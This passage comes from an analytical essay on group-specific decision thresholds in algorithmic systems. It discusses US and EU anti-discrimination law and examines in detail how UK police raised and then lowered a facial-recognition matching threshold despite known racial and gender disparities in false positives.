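Purdy and Glass defend different thresholds for different groups by arguing that preventing disparate impact can require disparate treatment. They cite research finding that methods without explicit thresholds still treat groups differently, through hidden changes to the model, and often work less well. In their view, explicit thresholds make the policy visible and serve the agency's commitment to equity. This is a good argument for transparency, but US courts may accept a race-neutral design choice while rejecting an explicit racial rule with the same effect.

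A stronger legal argument is that using different thresholds for different groups can correct a measurement error. If a score of 10 percent means a 15 percent risk in one group, different thresholds may be needed to treat people with the same risk alike. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let COMPAS take sex into account because this made its predictions more accurate. But that case concerned due process and sex, and courts are more suspicious of racial distinctions.

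This argument supports calibration better than equalized odds. Oregon's correction made scores less comparable across groups, so the state couldn't easily claim it was only correcting how it measured risk. It could claim to be remedying past discrimination, but courts usually want strong evidence of specific discrimination, and a gap in error rates doesn't provide that by itself. Hellman thinks the law leaves considerable room for using race to improve predictions, but not for setting a different cut-off for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect courts to apply their strictest review to such cut-offs.

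The legal case against using different cut-offs therefore seems stronger for race, especially in hiring and lending, where the rules are explicit. It is weaker for traits such as age in medicine, where doctors routinely use different cut-offs for medical reasons.

### European equality law and the AI Act

European law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, which is using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without an objective justification. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers welfare as well as employment and permits very few exceptions for direct discrimination by race or ethnic origin. It does not cover differences based on nationality as such, but Amsterdam's division between Western and non-Western nationalities could still raise questions about ethnic origin. Galdón-Clavell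 notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical test like the American 80 percent benchmark.

Supporters of group-specific thresholds can point to "positive action", which lets governments adopt measures to prevent or make up for disadvantage. But the EU's Court of Justice has been wary of automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically favored women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that left room to consider each candidate individually. A fixed threshold looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*, although having a person review each flagged case might bring it closer to the one in *Marschall*.

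The AI Act addresses developers' need for sensitive data to find and correct bias. As adopted in 2024, it lets providers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnic origin or health for this purpose when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

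Permission to use the data doesn't make it lawful to treat groups differently. The permission also suits some corrections better than others. A developer who reweights training data, as Amsterdam did, needs to know which group each person belongs to only while building and testing the model. An agency that uses group-specific thresholds needs to know this for every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a permission limited to detecting and correcting bias.

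Reweighting has another legal advantage, because two applicants with the same 15 facts get the same score whatever their nationality. A critic could object that the city still chose the weights by nationality to change who got flagged.

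## British police facial recognition: a threshold raised and lowered again

Oregon and Amsterdam tried to correct their models before relying on them, but British police had been using facial recognition software for about ten years when they learned how unequal its errors were. They reduced the disparity by raising the threshold for everyone, then restored the old one the following month because searches were producing fewer leads.

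### How a search works

The Police National Database, an intelligence system that UK police forces share, holds more than 19 million custody photos of people police have detained. Police can submit a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from a security camera or a phone, as a "probe image". Cognitec software scores how similar each custody photo is to the probe and lists the best matches above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks any match, and police are supposed to treat the result as a lead and look for other evidence.

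The "outcome" here is whether the person in the probe image has a photo in the database. The true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right photo. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return any photo.

A false positive therefore harms someone whose custody photo looks similar and whom police may now investigate, not the person in the probe image. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes many people whom police never charged, so the person wrongly listed may never have committed a crime. The published error rates are for the group of the person in the probe image, but most wrong candidates belong to the same group, so the rates are also a reasonable guide to who gets wrongly listed.

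### A month at the higher threshold

After an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, partly from internal police documents, that police chiefs learned of the results in September 2024. The software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which by its own account greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited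 benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The Home Office published the laboratory's findings on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had received them. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of them only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, since the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey made the raised threshold and its reversal public the following week. The Home Office and the council refused to tell them which threshold police were using.

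### Error rates at each setting

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photo in this database and 3,914 for people who didn't. The false positive rates were:

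| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |

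The true positive rates, which count a search as correct if the right photo is among the top two, were:

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
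| White men | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

Newspapers reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women (9.9 versus 0.1 percent at a threshold of 0.8). The gap is real, but the ratio is very imprecise. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. The rate for white people at that threshold equals its standard error, which suggests that all their false positives came from a single volunteer.

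The Home Office wrote that the software is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also wrote that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positive rates between groups are large.

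The number of people wrongly listed also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.7 if the probe images matched the mix of people police arrest. White men would be the largest group, at 29 percent, and Black women would be 9 percent. But white men are 69 percent of the arrests in that calculation and Black women 1 percent. The laboratory is right that the mix of probe images can affect the totals more than the algorithm does, but the disparity for a given search remains.

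### One higher threshold for everyone

A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate in every group, most where it was highest. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 shrinks the gap in that rate between Black and white women from 57 to 10 percentage points. Police don't need to know anyone's race to do this, so it avoids the legal objections to group-specific thresholds like Oregon's.

The ratio between the two groups' rates, however, rises from about 5 to about 100, because the rate for white women falls almost to zero. Someone who looked only at the ratio would think the higher threshold made the software less fair, even though about 62 fewer of every 100 searches for Black women who aren't in the database would return an innocent person.

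Equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates, and these move apart as the threshold rises. Fairlearn's measure, which is the larger of the two gaps, changes as follows:

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in false positive rate | 63 points | 37 points | 10 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| Largest gap in true positive rate | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point | 4 points | 16 points |
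| Equalized odds gap | 63 points | 37 points | 10 points | 4 points | 16 points |

Of these five settings, 0.85 comes closest to equalized odds. At 0.9 there are no false positives, but the software finds 99 percent of Asian men and only 83 percent of Black men. Missing a guilty suspect may benefit him, but it harms his victims. That harm would be uneven across groups if victims tend to belong to the same group as the suspect.

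The effect of raising the threshold depends on where it starts. At 0.85 instead of 0.8, the system misses 16 more people in every 1,000 searches for people in the database. In every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in it, 25 fewer return an innocent person, or 87 fewer if the searches are for Black women. Raising the threshold again, from 0.85 to 0.9, makes the system miss another 55 people and avoids only 2 more false positives, or 12 for Black women. As in cancer screening, whether each step is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is, and someone could easily accept the first step but reject the second.

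A classifier that flags everybody or nobody also has equal error rates, but at a threshold of 0.85 the software still found 97.4 percent of the people it should have, with almost no false positives.

The figures for false positives are probably too low, however, because the police database is about 100 times larger than the laboratory's, which creates more chances of a false match. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reports that in an earlier test of different software, a list ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches. If Cognitec's software behaved the same way, an overall false positive rate of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20 percent in a search of 19 million photos. This estimate is crude, partly because the real database has a different mix of people. Still, a threshold that produces almost no false positives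 in the laboratory could produce many in use, and the gaps between groups could be larger too.

### What the fall from 56 to 14 percent measures

The police chiefs' main evidence for the cost of the higher threshold was that far fewer searches returned a potential match. This figure combines correct matches that police lost with wrong ones that they no longer had to check. Both of these made-up examples fit it:

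| Out of 100 searches | Example 1, before and after | Example 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| List includes the right person | 15, 13 | 45, 13 |
| List has only wrong people | 41, 1 | 11, 1 |
| No potential match | 44, 86 | 44, 86 |

In the first example, police lose 2 correct matches and avoid 40 lists of innocent people, so the higher threshold is a clear improvement unless losing a match does extreme harm. In the second, they lose 32 correct matches and avoid only 10 such lists, so the complaints make sense.

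The laboratory's results look more like the first example, since even a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8 percent of correct matches. But the volunteers' photos were generally of good quality, while faces from security cameras are often blurred or partly hidden. Correct matches for such images get lower scores, so a higher threshold removes more of them. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scottish inspectors also found a sizable portion of custody photos from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition. If the 2 percent in its headline counts confirmed identifications, and other forces have similar results, most searches that return candidates may not include the right person, or police may find few matches they can confirm.

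Police could settle much of this with their own records. They could rerun past searches in which other evidence, such as fingerprints, later established who the suspect was, using both thresholds. This would show how many correct matches the higher threshold loses. They could also record how often operators and investigators reject a candidate, how often they investigate someone and then clear them, and how both rates differ by race, sex and age. Unsolved cases would remain uncertain, but police would no longer have to rely on the number of lists alone.

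The figure also leaves out one benefit of the higher threshold. A search can return the right person along with many wrong ones. A higher threshold may remove some of the wrong ones, but the search counts as a potential match either way.

### Who decided and who bore the errors

In the cancer and statin examples, lost performance was a good reason not to enforce equal error rates, because enforcing them could leave patients without care they needed. British police cited lost performance to justify keeping a disparity they knew about, without showing how much performance was lost.

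Black women had the highest false positive rate and gained the most from the higher threshold, and no other group got more false positives, so the change wasn't leveling down. It may have hurt victims of crimes that police would otherwise have solved, and people whom an uncaught offender might later harm. Their interests matter a great deal, and the police chiefs appealed to them. DESIblitz quotes the chiefs' lead for the database as saying that the decision to lower the threshold again "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

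The police also argued that human checks stop the software's errors from affecting investigations, and they reissued their training and guidance on these checks. This is reasonable if the checks work. But the software returns the people who look most like the suspect, so reviewers have to rule out the innocent people who are hardest to tell apart from the suspect. The laboratory tested only the software, so it didn't measure how well reviewers do this. Even if reviewers wrongly accept the same small share of false matches in every group, groups with more false matches will still have more innocent people under investigation.

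As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, has since linked retrospective facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

The people most exposed to the errors had no say in the decision. Police forces would lose leads under the higher threshold, and they complained to a council of police chiefs, which decided in their favor. People with photos in the database didn't know about the problem, so they could not object. The data protection regulator didn't know either. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, said "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted it would survive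 legal scrutiny.

British public bodies must consider how their policies could discriminate. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not done this properly. The duty doesn't require equal error rates, so the police chiefs could have met it and still chosen the lower threshold. But to make a convincing case for that choice, they would have needed to compare the correct matches lost at the higher threshold with the false matches avoided.

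### Live facial recognition and seven false matches

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people walking past a camera and compares them with a watchlist, usually of people the police or courts want to find. A false positive here affects the person scanned, whom officers may stop in the street. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, sued the Metropolitan Police (the Met) after a false match. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

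The Met and South Wales Police use software from the company NEC, which the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested. At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups, and the forces took this as evidence that their use was fair. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased, and Black people had significantly more of them than Asian or white people.

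The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) reports Fussey's objection that the result rested on only seven false matches. All seven were of people from ethnic minorities. The test lasted 34.5 hours in sunny weather.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose two groups are equally large, and false matches are really twice as common in one of them. With seven false matches in total, a standard test finds a significant difference only if all seven are in the same group, which would happen about 6 percent of the time. Even if false matches were ten times as common in one group, the test would miss the difference about half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore mean either that the groups are equal or that there were too few errors to detect a large gap.

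Results at nearby thresholds make the second explanation more likely. Black people had significantly more false positives at 0.58, and it would be strange if the cause disappeared at 0.6. The seven cases don't suggest equality either. About 58 percent of the laboratory's volunteers weren't white, so if false match rates were equal, and the false matches were independent and all involved volunteers, there was about a 2 percent chance that none of the seven would be white. But one person can cause several false matches, so the evidence may be weaker than this calculation implies.

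The Met replied that it now uses a threshold of 0.64, at which the test produced no false matches and so no significant difference. But a test with no false matches can't show whether false match rates differ. The test of the database software has the same weakness. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory considered the differences in false positive rates too small to assess as significant, but Black women had the highest rate, as they did at every lower threshold. To support a claim of equality, the laboratory would have to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and run enough searches to rule out a larger one.

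The Met's better argument is that false matches are rare for everyone. POST reports that only 10 of the Met's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false. If that's right, the absolute gap between groups must be small too, whatever the ratio. But a system that rarely makes errors can still be biased, and even a low error rate adds up when police scan millions of faces.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition because of possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

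### New software and new rules

The trade-off police faced in 2024 was partly a result of old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since. A more accurate algorithm can reduce false positives without losing as many correct matches.

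The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. In December 2025, it wrote that police could use this algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance, and that it planned to test the algorithm in operation early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, makes the stronger claim that the algorithm is "without bias" and says it will be available to forces from 2027. The laboratory tested the replacement with a similar method and dataset, so the absence of a significant difference may again be weak evidence of equality. The threshold police choose also matters, because the earlier statement covered only some settings.

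In the meantime, police kept using the old system. The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine retrospective facial recognition, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account from a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the main findings. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That figure may include searches of other databases, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56 percent from 2024. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough further checks. Forces didn't always record their searches, and they kept custody photos that they should have deleted.

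These findings weaken the argument that human checks made the lower threshold safe. Without complete records, police also can't tell how often the checks fail or for whom. Every photo that a force should have deleted but kept puts someone at needless risk of a false match.

The government plans to require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race in any such technology that law enforcement uses. A new watchdog would oversee its use and could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. Police chiefs already had the test results when they lowered the threshold in 2024, so testing alone would not have prevented that decision. The announcement includes no rule for choosing a threshold after a test finds a disparity, and no requirement to publish the threshold in use.

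William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed several gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The government has yet to put the details before Parliament in its Police Reform Bill.
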